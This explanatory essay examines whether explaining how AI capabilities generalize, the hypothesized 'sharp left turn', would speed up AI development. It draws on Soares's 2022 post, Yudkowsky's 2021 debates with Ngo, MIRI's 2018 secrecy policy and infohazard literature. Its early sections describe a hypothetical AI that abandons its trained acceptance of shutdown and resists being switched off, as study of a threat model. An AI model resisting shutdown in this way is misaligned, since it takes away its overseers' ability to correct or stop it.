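# Would explaining how AI capabilities generalize speed up AI capabilities?

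## The sharp left turn and the explanation its proponents withhold

The sharp left turn is a hypothetical event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system quickly becomes good at many kinds of task it never practised, but the training that had kept it doing what its developers wanted does not carry over to those tasks. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, named it in 2022. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, holds much the same view. Both still argue for it in public, and MIRI announced in 2025 that they had written a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

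Soares and Yudkowsky have published an outline of why they expect AI to develop this way. Yudkowsky has declined to publish the details behind his own view because he thinks a correct account would help leading AI developers build more capable AI.

A capability is anything an AI system can do, whatever people use it for. Driving a child to school and driving a getaway car take the same skill. Generalization means performing well on tasks or in situations unlike those in training, as when someone who learned to drive a small car on quiet roads manages a van in a foreign city. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers or users intend. A taxi driver who takes a long route to run up the meter is not aligned with his passenger, however well he knows the streets. Skill can also carry over to a new situation when alignment does not. A driver who has learned not to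 overcharge on the routes his employer checks may move to a new city, learn its streets in a week, and overcharge there.

An information hazard, or infohazard, is true information whose spread may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Information Hazards* (2011), which catalogues many types. In one of his examples, a burglar can rob a family more easily if he knows where they keep their money and when they will be home. Bostrom separates hazardous data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from hazardous ideas, which can do damage without any detailed specification. The idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared team needs. An explanation of how AI capabilities generalize would be a hazardous idea, if it is an infohazard at all. Calling it an infohazard does not settle whether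 anyone should keep it secret, because Bostrom deliberately leaves open how such harms compare with the benefits of knowledge.

### Soares's post of June 2022

Soares set out the idea in *A central AI alignment problem*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk. He guesses that some team will eventually train an AI that generalizes far enough beyond its training to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, and to threaten the whole world more or less single-handedly. The AI would probably not need to practice its most skilled feats. He points out that humans reached the moon without generations of natural selection for rocket engineering.

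He illustrates what goes wrong with an invented company called OpenMind. Its engineers train AI systems in video games and simulations, where they give the systems objectives in plain English and teach them to let certain characters remove them from the game and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft. The systems also give good answers to moral dilemmas, and the engineers conclude that alignment was easy. Then one system takes the sharp left turn. Its training not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely still works in the new circumstances, but its training to accept shutdown fails, and the system begins to resist.

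Soares explains the difference with the image of an "attractor well", a hollow that a ball rolls into from many different starting points. In his view, good thinking has such a well, so many kinds of training push an AI toward general competence. Different tasks teach it the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully because a simple logical structure underlies them all, much as arithmetic underlies every case of pooling apples and sharing them out. He sees no equally strong pull on the AI's goals, so the well has what he calls a free parameter, which is whatever the system is trying to achieve.

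Soares also thinks that competence tends to break the alignment a system already has. A system that can plan well can work out that it will achieve almost any aim more reliably if nobody switches it off. He expects this reason to avoid shutdown to override the system's trained habit of accepting it, unless researchers first solve the underlying technical problem. None of this requires an AI that redesigns itself, just as humans outstripped the other animals without being able to rebuild their own brains.

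Soares does not give a full mechanism, meaning a causal account of why and when capabilities generalize that is detailed enough to yield predictions. He explains broadly why they generalize but says little about when, and he does not estimate how much training, or what system design, would bring the turn about. A commenter on the post illustrated this gap by imagining someone before the industrial revolution who reasoned that matter and energy are fundamentally the same thing, that people would soon command huge amounts of energy, and that they would therefore soon create huge amounts of matter. The conclusion is false even though the premises are true, because making a little matter takes an enormous amount of energy. The commenter asked what the corresponding constants are for intelligence, and why they should make an AI pursue goals coherently before, or at about the same time as, it surpasses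 humans at science. A full mechanism would have to answer these questions. Soares's post does not, though other people have published mechanisms of their own.

Much of the post's persuasive force comes from an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on the most copies of their genes, whether through their own offspring or through relatives, a measure biologists call inclusive genetic fitness. Those ancestors evolved hunger and sexual desire, which promoted fitness, but no desire for fitness itself. This hardly affected their behaviour while they could not reason about genes. Their descendants can, yet they use their intelligence to build rockets and invent condoms. In Soares's reading, the human ability to think generalized from life on the savannah to reaching the moon, but humans' alignment with the target of selection did not. Critics dispute both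 parts of this argument. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the human leap in capability happened for reasons specific to evolution, so it gives no reason to expect a similar leap in AI training. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that humans are vastly more successful than other apes by any measure of genetic fitness, so evolution arguably hit its target rather well.

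Soares says that in the post he is "flatly summarizing" his point instead of arguing for it, that he took the text out of a larger post, and that he is not very happy with it. In his fifth footnote, he answers the complaint that such a view is unfalsifiable because its holders seem ready to go on believing that alignment is hard whatever they observe. He replies that he is naming in advance some results that he would not count as evidence against his view, such as a language model that answers moral questions as well as it answers others. He concedes that people who doubt the view now are likely to go on doubting it until it is too late, because most of the advance evidence he expects is already in. He says he could change his mind if an AI passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, though he cannot specify the thresholds and only hopes to recognize them when he sees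 them. A technical understanding of intelligence could also change his mind.

That second possibility matters for secrecy. A full explanation of the mechanism would be technical knowledge about intelligence, so it might help a developer. It could also show that Soares is wrong, or persuade the people who doubt him.

### What Yudkowsky declined to explain

The clearest evidence that anyone withholds such an explanation comes from a series of written debates that MIRI hosted in the autumn of 2021, the year before Soares's post. The debates were about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason and learn across roughly the range of subjects that people can. MIRI published the logs, which it called "deliberately highly unedited and raw". The preface to the first debate, between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo, says that the transcripts are a complete record and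 that no substantive content was removed apart from some names. So where a detailed answer is missing from these logs, Yudkowsky chose not to write it there.

The matter came to a head over the difference between humans and chimpanzees. In a document of 25 September, Ngo argued that the underlying mechanisms of thought do not differ greatly between the two species. He attributed the difference to humans' bigger brains, small adaptations that make them much better at learning from one another, and a rich culture to learn from. AI systems train on the products of human culture from the start, so Ngo did not expect them to make a comparable leap later. He added that Yudkowsky did not seem to have a compelling rival explanation and was extrapolating without one.

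Yudkowsky answered in a comment the same day. He indicated that he did have a more detailed picture, but said there were obvious reasons why "the greater Earth does not benefit" when he wins a debate by correctly listing the capabilities that AGI needs and that systems built like GPT lack. (The standard example at the time was GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released in 2020.) He added that nobody else who understood the situation well would publicly describe such things in a form they believed correct, and that he preferred not to argue convincingly but wrongly. Four days later, Ngo apologized for the mistaken inference, called the matter a big sticking point in the debate, and asked how they might continue "while avoiding infohazards".

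When Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a later session, Ngo asked how to proceed, given that Yudkowsky thought it would be wrong to explain his model of the chimpanzee–human difference directly. Yudkowsky proposed an indirect argument, based on the idea that people can sometimes tell which way a piece of knowledge would change their views before they have it. Some forecasters, for instance, estimate how much computation AGI will need by comparing it with the human brain. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who learned how the first AGI really uses computation would trust that comparison less, whatever the details were. He said he had specific ideas about how to reach AGI other than by enlarging existing systems. He didn't want to state them because doing so would not be best for Earth if they were correct, and using them to win the argument would not be sound if they were incorrect.

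Ngo was not persuaded. He said that the more he had learned about the human case, the less he expected AI to repeat it, which was the opposite of what Yudkowsky predicted. Soares, the moderator, remarked that Ngo seemed to want Yudkowsky either to back down or to clarify. Yudkowsky then conceded that he did not know how to make the abstract argument work for exactly the point Ngo cared about. He was offering one way past what he called the obvious dilemma: stating a correct theory of what would make AGI capable is "a disservice to Earth", while an argument that rests on an incorrect theory "is not sound".

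The remark is about theories of what makes AI capable, not all discussion of AI, and it refers to an obstacle that had already stopped this particular debate. It also describes how Yudkowsky screened his own answers for their value to developers. Later in the session, Ngo asked whether he would be comfortable discussing in public the cognitive steps needed to invent nanotechnology (machinery built at the scale of molecules). Yudkowsky listed some, including thinking outside the box, discarding old generalizations and finding new ways to represent a question. He said he hoped these answers were "sufficiently useless to AI developers" to be safe.

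### What readers infer about Soares

The evidence is much thinner for Soares's post. A LessWrong user who reviewed it some time after publication, in a comment headed *Sharp Left Turn*, called it one of the most important posts of 2022. The reviewer was puzzled that so many people in the field had read it and missed its central point, a claim about specific dynamics in training, and offered four possible reasons: the problem might be hard to communicate, Soares might have put too little effort into the writing, the post might be poorly suited to general readers, or it might have "tried hard not to communicate something related".

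This is a guess, and the reviewer admits in the same comment to not having worked on the problem and not understanding it well. The reviewer cites no conversation with Soares, and Soares never mentions secrecy or infohazards in the post. He says he was summarizing part of a longer text, which is enough to explain why the post is thin. Suspicion is still reasonable, because he led MIRI in 2018 when it decided to keep its research private by default (Axios, *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, 2018).

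In the 2021 logs, Yudkowsky declined to state specific ideas about how to reach AGI because, he said, they might be true. The public has only his word that they are correct or that they amount to a worked-out theory. They also may not be the mechanism missing from Soares's post. His ideas would describe what AI systems of that time lacked, while the mechanism would explain why alignment fails to keep up once capabilities generalize. Yudkowsky has been more forthcoming about that failure. According to MIRI's summary of the debates, he spent part of November 2021 discussing it on the record with another researcher, Rohin Shah. The two accounts overlap wherever the reason for the failure depends on how general competence arises, and there an author could hardly give one in full without giving some of the other. If someone who had the missing mechanism published it, would AI advance faster, and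 would the harm from that outweigh the gain?

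## The argument for keeping the explanation secret

Yudkowsky gave his reasons for silence in passing, during a debate about something else. Together with the secrecy policy that MIRI explained in 2018, his remarks are enough to reconstruct an argument with five premises:

1. The person keeping the secret has a correct mechanism.
2. A developer, meaning a company or group that trains leading AI models, could use the mechanism to build more capable AI.
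3. Developers lack the mechanism and would not soon find it themselves.
4. Developers would notice the mechanism if someone published it, and would act on it.
5. The harm of more capable AI arriving earlier exceeds what secrecy costs.

Therefore, the person should withhold the mechanism, which means keeping it from the public, whether or not a chosen few hear it.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. If the mechanism is wrong, developers who rely on it will mostly waste their time, and critics who read the explanation could point out the mistake. A theory can be wrong overall and still contain a useful part, so the first premise only requires that the parts a developer would use are correct. Even a correct mechanism may not give developers anything new to do. Astronomers can explain why stars explode, but they can't use the explanation to make one explode. The second premise therefore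 requires a capability insight, which is an idea that lets developers build more capable AI, or build it sooner or more cheaply.

The third premise concerns counterfactual impact, the difference an act makes compared with what would have happened without it. If a developer's own staff would reach the same idea in three months, publishing it saves the developer three months at most, and if they already have it, publishing saves no time. The fourth premise matters because an explanation can't speed up capabilities unless a developer uses it, and researchers publish far more than anyone can read, while trying out an idea on a leading model is expensive. Even if the first four premises are true, publication could still be right, for instance if the same explanation showed researchers how to keep AI aligned.

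A person can act on these premises without being certain of them. Someone who gives each of the first four an 80 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should put the chance that all four hold at about 41 per cent. At 60 per cent each, it is about 13 per cent. They would then multiply that chance by the harm of earlier capability and compare the result with the harm secrecy would do. The possibility of human extinction does not settle the matter, though it can make even a 13 per cent chance look decisive, because publication might also reduce the risk of extinction by helping alignment research or by convincing governments that the danger is real.

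The first four premises are empirical. Outsiders can look for evidence on the second, third and fourth without seeing the secret, but only someone who has seen it can check the first. The fifth is partly empirical, since it depends on how much sooner capable AI would arrive and how much research secrecy would hold back. People who agree on those facts could still disagree about whether the cures that earlier AI might bring are worth a higher chance that everyone dies, and whether one person may make that choice for the rest. Earlier capability is most dangerous if alignment fails to keep up with it, and a full explanation of the mechanism would be some of the best evidence on whether it does. Because that explanation is secret, the public has to take part of the fifth premise on trust, along with the first.

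### Who would gain from publication

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask much the same questions about AI research that criminals or hostile states might misuse, such as software that imitates a person's voice. They say that how much a paper helps attackers depends on whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, and whether they could understand and apply it. They ask the same about defenders, and also whether a good defence exists and how hard it would be to spread. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would increase misuse on balance in a significant fraction of cases. They don't count the other benefits of science, so their conclusion is only one part of a decision about publishing.

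AI developers are not attackers in this sense, because the fear is that they will lose control of a system while trying to build a useful one. In an appendix, Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that their framework also covers people who use a technology negligently or put other goals ahead of avoiding its risks. They point out that in these cases, unlike in deliberate misuse, researchers can fix the technology itself, and may delay publication until they have. Applied to the sharp left turn, this would mean waiting to publish the mechanism until somebody knows how to make alignment generalize too.

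Shevlane and Dafoe's account of who gains most from a publication gives a reason to doubt the third premise. The biggest gains go to readers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Leading AI developers can apply almost anything, so they are in this zone only if they couldn't have made the discovery themselves. This is true in the extreme that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Einstein case", where only a handful of the world's most capable scientists could produce the knowledge. The argument for secrecy is strongest if the mechanism is close to an Einstein case. If it is an ordinary good idea, the leading developers could have discovered it, and the developers slightly behind them gain most.

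Shevlane and Dafoe also reject a common excuse for publishing, that another group will soon publish the same thing. Every group could use that excuse, so they want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. This reasoning helps answer the objection that another safety researcher will reveal the explanation, because safety researchers can agree to keep quiet. It doesn't address the possibility that a developer's staff will work out the mechanism on their own.

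### MIRI's policy of 2018

The fullest published defence of keeping this kind of research private is a November 2018 post by Nate Soares, written with help from several MIRI staff, that explains MIRI's policy. Under this new policy, which MIRI called "nondisclosed-by-default", it would keep most results to itself unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. Soares said he was describing what he believed, not offering an argument that would persuade any rational person to do the same.

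The research was an attempt at what MIRI calls deconfusion, which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. Soares gives the example of infinity. The best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about subtracting infinity from both sides of an equation, but a student today need not be, because later mathematicians worked out coherent concepts. MIRI hoped to do the same for the idea of aiming a powerful AI system at a chosen goal. It was also looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections that developers use to train most current models. A theory of why capabilities generalize would also be basic research on intelligence.

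Soares considered two ways such research might turn out and gave an analogy for each. One is interval arithmetic. A computer stores numbers to a limited number of digits, so its calculations can contain small errors. Interval arithmetic keeps track of a lower and an upper bound instead of a single value. For the square root of a number between 1.9 and 2.1, it gives a range from about 1.37 to 1.45. The user knows how large the error could be, but the calculation is no faster. Discovering interval arithmetic therefore carries no risk of speeding up the matrix multiplications on which AI training depends. Soares wrote that if MIRI's insights were like this, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible so that the people building AI would adopt them.

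The other analogy is probability theory. It cannot pick out pictures of cats, and a programmer can build software that does so without thinking much about probability. But probability and statistics were central to how people discovered machine learning, and researchers still use them to think about their algorithms. If MIRI's insights were like probability theory, Soares thought it much less clear that spreading them would do good, though he did not say it would do harm. In 2011, Bostrom had similarly listed the foundations of probability theory among the fields from which AI pioneers might benefit.

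The example also shows how much harm secrecy could do. Mathematicians began to develop probability theory in the seventeenth century, about three hundred years before anyone trained a neural network to recognize a picture. If they had hidden it to prevent dangerous machines, the world would have gone without modern insurance, clinical trials and much of physics in the meantime. Soares's worry is more reasonable when an insight can be used soon after it is found, and he was thinking of ideas that might follow five or ten years later.

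MIRI did not think anyone could tell beforehand which analogy would fit. An insight that clears up a basic confusion may lead to other ideas that its discoverer can't foresee. Alignment research is also so close to capabilities research that Soares thought many insights should count as "potentially capabilities-relevant until proven harmless". He concluded that MIRI should be cautious and delay release, perhaps for a very long time, because it can take years to see where an insight leads. Delay also lets MIRI decide later which findings to develop and whom to tell, whereas nobody can take back a published idea.

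Biosecurity researchers have given similar advice. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) argues that uncertainty about how hazardous a finding is should usually make people more careful, because underestimating the danger has worse consequences than overestimating it. Information that clarifies the hazard is therefore very valuable, the paper adds. So waiting makes most sense if someone uses the time to find out whether the insight is dangerous, which a small group working in private may have trouble doing.

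Soares also argued that privacy helps researchers think. Many people at MIRI, including him, noticed that they shied away from new ideas whose consequences for capabilities they had not yet examined. Examining those consequences took so much effort that they seldom did it. MIRI then tried closed retreats and closed rooms, where everyone understood that nobody would share an idea outside the group without a long process and everyone's support. Researchers reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely there. In *On MIRI's new research directions*, a forum discussion of the policy, one commenter recognized the same problem from biosecurity, where people avoid publicly discussing how to prevent an attack in case they give somebody the idea.

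The evidence for this effect is a handful of people's reports about their own thinking, and Soares gives no measure of what the private research produced. The effect is still a plausible reason to do early research in private, even if every fear about capabilities turns out to be, in Soares's words, "paranoid or silly". The policy let researchers share an idea with colleagues first and consider afterwards whether to make it public. But the effect is not a reason to withhold a finished explanation, because freedom to think matters most while researchers are still developing it.

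The same is true of his remark that early results are of little use to others. Soares compared MIRI's notes to the journals of Michael Faraday, who recorded his discoveries about electricity and magnetism in hundreds of pages that James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into three lines of equations. Most scientists could wait for Maxwell's equations, and Soares thought they could wait for a similarly condensed version of MIRI's work. A mechanism detailed enough to yield predictions would be closer to Maxwell's equations than to Faraday's journals. The reason in the 2018 post that applies most directly to such a mechanism is the fear that it would help developers.

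Soares conceded that this fear is weaker if AGI is near. If deep learning, the training of large neural networks, is about to produce AGI, then a new theory from MIRI has little time to influence how developers get there. Most of the theory's effect would come from its direct use in making deep-learning systems safe. In 2018, some at MIRI thought AGI might well be close, but others disagreed, and Soares did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI was close. Participants in the forum discussion also noticed that the argument depends on how near AGI is. One suggested that a person could consistently support secrecy about fundamental theories of intelligence and openness about ways to align existing kinds of systems, since the two policies would help in different futures.

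He also listed what the policy would cost:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers.
- It would do less to speed up the work of researchers elsewhere.
- It would get fewer insights and less feedback from people outside.
- Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support.
- Keeping secrets would take effort and strain relationships.

MIRI, which moved its main efforts away from this research two years later, expected these drawbacks to be substantial. It planned to offset some of the damage to recruitment, was not very worried about helping outside researchers less, and expected to bear the other drawbacks in full. It still predicted that its research would go faster overall. One participant in the forum discussion, who was planning a dissertation on related problems, expected to be frustrated at duplicating MIRI's insights but understood why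 MIRI wanted to keep them private. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios that the policy was useful if only because it would provide data on what happens when a research organization adopts it.

### Soares on interpretability

Five years later, in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares (2023) applied the argument to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained AI model. He supported the research but did not think all of it should stay open indefinitely. He urged researchers to keep findings closed if they could significantly advance the most capable systems. He guessed that the field was not yet close to such findings and that closing it would stunt its growth. But he expected that if the field ever understood AI well enough to make a real difference to safety, it would stumble on serious capability improvements first, so it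 would have to go private before then. In the meantime, he said he would welcome a network of researchers across organizations who shared findings freely and promised not to use them to advance capabilities.

In 2018, MIRI kept results private unless it had a reason to release them, but Soares would now leave interpretability research open until it gets dangerous. That requires researchers to see the danger coming, which the 2018 post called very difficult. Soares offers no test for recognizing it. He says that he has no good solutions and that researchers must judge the trade-off for themselves. He also writes that keeping direct capabilities research private matters much more, and that anyone campaigning for secrecy should start there.

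Several commenters questioned the balance of harms and benefits. One argued that Soares was treating interpretability as a search for one big insight, when much of its value lies in software tools that improve because thousands of people use them and complain about them. This commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if it meant that everyone could look inside their models and did so. Another said that interpretability had not yet improved anything, for capabilities or for alignment. A third had seen only two papers in which it led to better language models, both recent and from the same laboratory. The point about tools is a weaker argument against keeping the mechanism behind the sharp left turn secret, because a mechanism is a single explanation and does not need thousands of users to improve it, although it does need people to test it.

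### The idea, the details and the signpost

Bostrom's distinction between hazardous ideas and hazardous data helps identify what would be dangerous to publish. So does another type he describes, the attention hazard, which is the danger of pointing out something potent even though it is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has to search through many options, and a warning about the worst one shortens the search.

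The general idea of the sharp left turn has been public since Soares's 2022 post. The details the post leaves out are closest to what Bostrom means by data. Someone who wanted to keep these details secret could in principle publish an explanation without them, but a skilled developer might work them out alone if the core of the mechanism is a simple idea.

The attention hazard is easier to overlook. The mechanism might already be described in an old paper that few people read. If Yudkowsky named that paper as the correct account, he would reveal nothing new but might still lead a developer's best engineers to study it. The argument for secrecy can therefore apply even to a published explanation, if developers don't know it is the right one. Refusing to speak can also draw attention. Bostrom warns that clumsy secrecy often backfires because people infer that a hidden idea must be valuable.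 His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Yudkowsky took a small risk of this kind when he said publicly that he had specific ideas about how to reach AGI, though he didn't indicate where to look for them.

Lewis and colleagues argue that when a dangerous project needs several pieces of knowledge, the hardest piece to discover is the most hazardous to reveal. That piece could be an innovation with many applications or a practical knack, not only an experimental result. They also warn that information can substitute for other resources. A developer short of computing power would gain most from an explanation that reduced the need for it.

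Bostrom uses the term "development hazards" for risks that come from progress in a field of knowledge. These risks can arise without an enemy, and he notes that they come with even welcome advances such as lower infant mortality. He thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it, because the benefits of knowledge are so large. He also observes that policies of secrecy have often served special interests.

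### The argument since 2025

MIRI's researchers now make a version of the argument that depends less on how close AGI is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would limit how much computation anyone may use to train an AI. It would also ban research that advances toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The researchers call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but consider these necessary because better algorithms would make the limit on computation ineffective.

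By the estimate they use, the number of operations needed to train an AI to a given level falls to a third each year. After five years, a developer would need less than half of one per cent of the original amount. A single idea can also reduce the requirement sharply. The transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of 7.2, according to the same line of research. The treaty would forbid training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. With another idea as good as the transformer, a developer who stayed within that limit could match a system that once took 7.2 × 10<sup>24</sup>. That is more than the roughly 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> that Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Such ideas especially concern them because there could be little warning. They also worry about approaches other than deep learning, because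 these would probably need far less computation and a limit on computation might not stop them.

An explanation of why capabilities generalize could be such an idea, if it showed developers how to get the same breadth of skill from less training. This weakens the concession Soares made in 2018. Even if the leading developers need no new insight to reach AGI, a cheaper route would matter to everyone who cannot afford the current one, and to any government trying to stop them. But this version of the argument needs a stronger second premise, because the explanation would have to save computation on a large scale. Scher and colleagues show that some ideas have done so, but not that a theory of generalization would.

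*Why a research ban?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, calls research into better AI algorithms "a lethal poison for humanity". It proposes making it illegal to publish such algorithms and estimates that this would deter perhaps 99.9 per cent of people, but gives no evidence for the figure. *Article VIII* of the supplement's draft treaty would forbid countries to publish, teach or share banned research. Regulators could ban any improvement in training methods that makes leading models more capable. They would have to decide whether this covered an explanation of how capabilities generalize, since an explanation is not itself a training method.

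A ban would make two of the premises easier to defend. Voluntary secrecy lasts only as long as everyone involved keeps quiet. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes an imagined team that accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV. Most of the scientists think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. A law would give the dissenter a strong reason to stay silent. It would also slow developers' own search, making them less likely to find the mechanism soon. No such law exists, so anyone who withholds the mechanism today is relying on developers not to find it first. Outsiders can't easily check how far along developers are, because companies increasingly keep their algorithmic insights unpublished for commercial reasons, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025)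 points out.

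## What kind of explanation a developer could use

The second premise in the argument for secrecy is that a developer could use the mechanism to build more capable AI. Whether that is true depends on the kind of explanation. Suppose a baker has only ever made flatbread. A visitor could show her a risen loaf, describe how the dough swelled after an hour, or give her a rule for how long such dough takes to double at each temperature. He could also tell her that yeast gives off gas and kneaded dough traps it, so she should add yeast and knead for longer, or he could give her a recipe with weights and times. People might call any of these an explanation of risen bread, but only the last two would tell her what to do differently.

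If an engineer at a leading developer read an explanation of why capabilities generalize suddenly, what could she do that she couldn't do before?

If an explanation shows only that something can be done, a developer can use it to ask for funding to attempt it. Knowing that the search isn't hopeless is useful when each attempt is expensive, but it doesn't help her decide where to look. We already know that general intelligence is possible, because humans have it.

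Describing a pattern after the fact helps a little more. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes how a small simulated agent learned to find cheese in a maze through reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts a task, receives a score, and shifts towards whatever scored well. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The agent's behaviour changed in distinct phases. It first moved up or left with equal probability, then headed reliably for the top-left region, and finally went straight to the cheese wherever it was. An engineer who knows this might recognize a plateau in her own training run as a phase and let the run continue, but she still can't make the next phase come sooner.

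Some laws that predict results are much more useful than others. Under the Price equation, from evolutionary biology, a trait's average level changes from one generation to the next by its covariance with relative fitness, a measure of how strongly the two vary together. In reinforcement learning, the score takes the place of fitness. If long answers happen to score better, answers will get longer even if nobody meant to reward length. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this with artificial traits that correlate with answer quality but play no part in the reward, and the equation tracks their spread very well. The engineer could use the equation to work out why a habit is spreading through her model. But she has to measure the covariance as training proceeds, so she can't use it alone to predict how the model will do on tasks she hasn't tried.

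The law in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) is much more useful to a developer. Reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many ways at once. The paper reports that a single component of this change accounts for over 99 per cent of the improvement in reasoning and develops along a straight line. A developer can therefore extrapolate from the beginning of a run to the model she wants to make, instead of training it all the way. This makes training up to 2.5 times faster and keeps more than 96 per cent of the reasoning performance.

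A developer can use a mechanism directly if she controls one of the causes, such as the number of layers in her network. The Decoder's *RL agents go from face-planting to parkour* reports that a team from Princeton University and the Warsaw University of Technology tried networks of up to 1,024 layers, while most reinforcement learning systems use two to five. With four layers, a simulated humanoid threw itself towards its goal. With 16 it walked upright, and with 256 it vaulted over walls. Performance jumped once the network passed a critical depth, but only if the team combined three known techniques for keeping deep networks stable.

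A developer who has a full recipe can run it without working out the details herself. Getting from a published method to a recipe has also become quicker. NVIDIA's *How to Run an Autoresearch Workflow with RL Agent Skills* describes how a coding agent read a research paper, planned an implementation, wrote and tested the code for the paper's algorithm, and began a ten-hour training run to validate it. People still set the goals and reviewed the milestones. So if a published mechanism already implies an algorithm, holding back the implementation details gives less protection than it would have a few years ago. If it doesn't, somebody still has to invent the algorithm.

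### The accounts already in print

Several people have published explanations of how capabilities might suddenly start to generalize. A developer can act on such an explanation if it implies a change to the training data, the training objective, the network architecture, or the amount of computation.

By this standard, Soares's attractor well gives a developer very little to use. Its only hint, which concerns data, is that many different kinds of training teach the same lessons. A commenter under the post quoted Ronny Fernandez's reason for expecting such a well, which is that ideal agency has a short description and human values don't. That would suggest using an objective that favours simple solutions, but engineers have long done this by penalizing needlessly complicated models.

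In 2022, a group of alignment researchers trying to make the sharp left turn more concrete gave a far more specific explanation. They thought capabilities would generalize far once a system did much of its learning or reasoning outside the training process, much as human culture advances faster than human genes. The system might write notes to itself, search for better prompts, or gain a memory that accumulates knowledge. It might also come across an explanation of step-by-step reasoning that let it do a week's worth of thinking with the computation it previously needed for a day's. They proposed that the change might be sudden because many skills could improve steadily while the lack of one other skill limited how effective they were. When the system acquired that skill, perhaps an understanding of its own situation, all the others would become more effective at once.

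An engineer could act on several of these ideas. Memory and note-taking are changes to the architecture or to the software around a model, and longer reasoning is a change in how the model spends computation. Since then, OpenAI has trained its o-series models to reason at length before answering, and NVIDIA's coding agent has used an add-on that preserved its memory of a session. The developers probably didn't need a forum post about AI risk to think of these changes. The idea of a missing skill is different, because the researchers could only guess which skill it was, and knowing that would be a capability insight.

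The reviewer who suspected Soares of holding something back gives an explanation, in a comment under his post, that is mainly about goals. The reviewer suggests that early in reinforcement learning, a network may be a loose bundle of rules of thumb that together roughly pursue some aim. The parts that are better at achieving goals score higher, so training strengthens them until the bundle becomes, gradually or suddenly, a single coherent agent. This agent stores its goals differently from the bundle, and training rewards it for competence but doesn't make it keep the bundle's goals. An engineer learns from this that reinforcement learning can produce coherent agents, but not which tasks to use, how long to train or how large the network should be.

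Researchers can make the reviewer's idea usable by making it quantitative. *Trait Hitchhiking* points out that a trait cannot spread, however well it correlates with reward, if none of the model's attempts display it. So a developer who wants reinforcement learning to favour a general way of thinking should make sure the model sometimes thinks that way beforehand, for instance by training it on worked examples. This is a change to the data, and a fairly obvious one to anyone who has trained a language model.

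Pope's account of the human leap is the clearest causal story of the five. He argues that nearly everything an animal learns dies with it and only its genes pass to the next generation, whereas culture let humans pass on what they learned. He supposes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation. Even if only a ten-thousandth of what people learned survived them, he calculates, culture would still have advanced about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. An engineer could apply this by keeping what a system has learned instead of throwing it away. Pope thinks AI developers already do, because they put most of their computation into one large training run instead of starting millions of small learners and deleting them. If he is right, they have no comparable waste to eliminate, and his explanation is useless to them.

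A critic who replied to Pope disputed that the bottleneck is gone, pointing out that GPT-4 does not retain what you explain to it in one chat when you open another. A developer who accepted both Pope's account of humans and the critic's view of AI would conclude that models should retain what they learn during use. Other researchers openly look to evolution for engineering ideas. *Evolution and the Knightian Blind Spot of Machine Learning* identifies ways evolution produces creatures that cope with unforeseen situations, and discusses how algorithms might do the same. Pope himself described two routes by which AI might still advance very fast, and a developer could try to build either. AI systems could contribute to AI research, or they could seek out new training data for themselves.

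In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of this debate, Byrnes (2025) argues that Pope explains only part of what humans can do. In Byrnes's view, open-ended progress requires generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and accumulating them so that new ideas build on old. Mathematicians locked in a building with pens and paper for a month will come out knowing more mathematics. They can do this without a computer to check their proofs because they have what he calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is coherent. When he wrote the review, he thought publicly available AI models could generate ideas but did not, to any significant degree, select and accumulate good ones. He expects the sharp left turn when AI can do all three in any field.

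This reads like a specification that an engineer could use to write a test for the missing ability. She could also build the loop wherever a computer can judge the results, as developers had already done for mathematics with proof-checking software. Elsewhere she would need to know how to train discernment. *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* suggests that nobody can tell her, because scientists rely on judgement and rules of thumb that they can't fully put into words, much less turn into a training objective. Byrnes doesn't say how to do it either. Replying to a comment on the review, he said he was agnostic about whether the change would be a big advance in algorithms or a smaller adjustment to training, and added, "I have opinions, but they're out-of-scope." He gave no sign that he considered those opinions dangerous.

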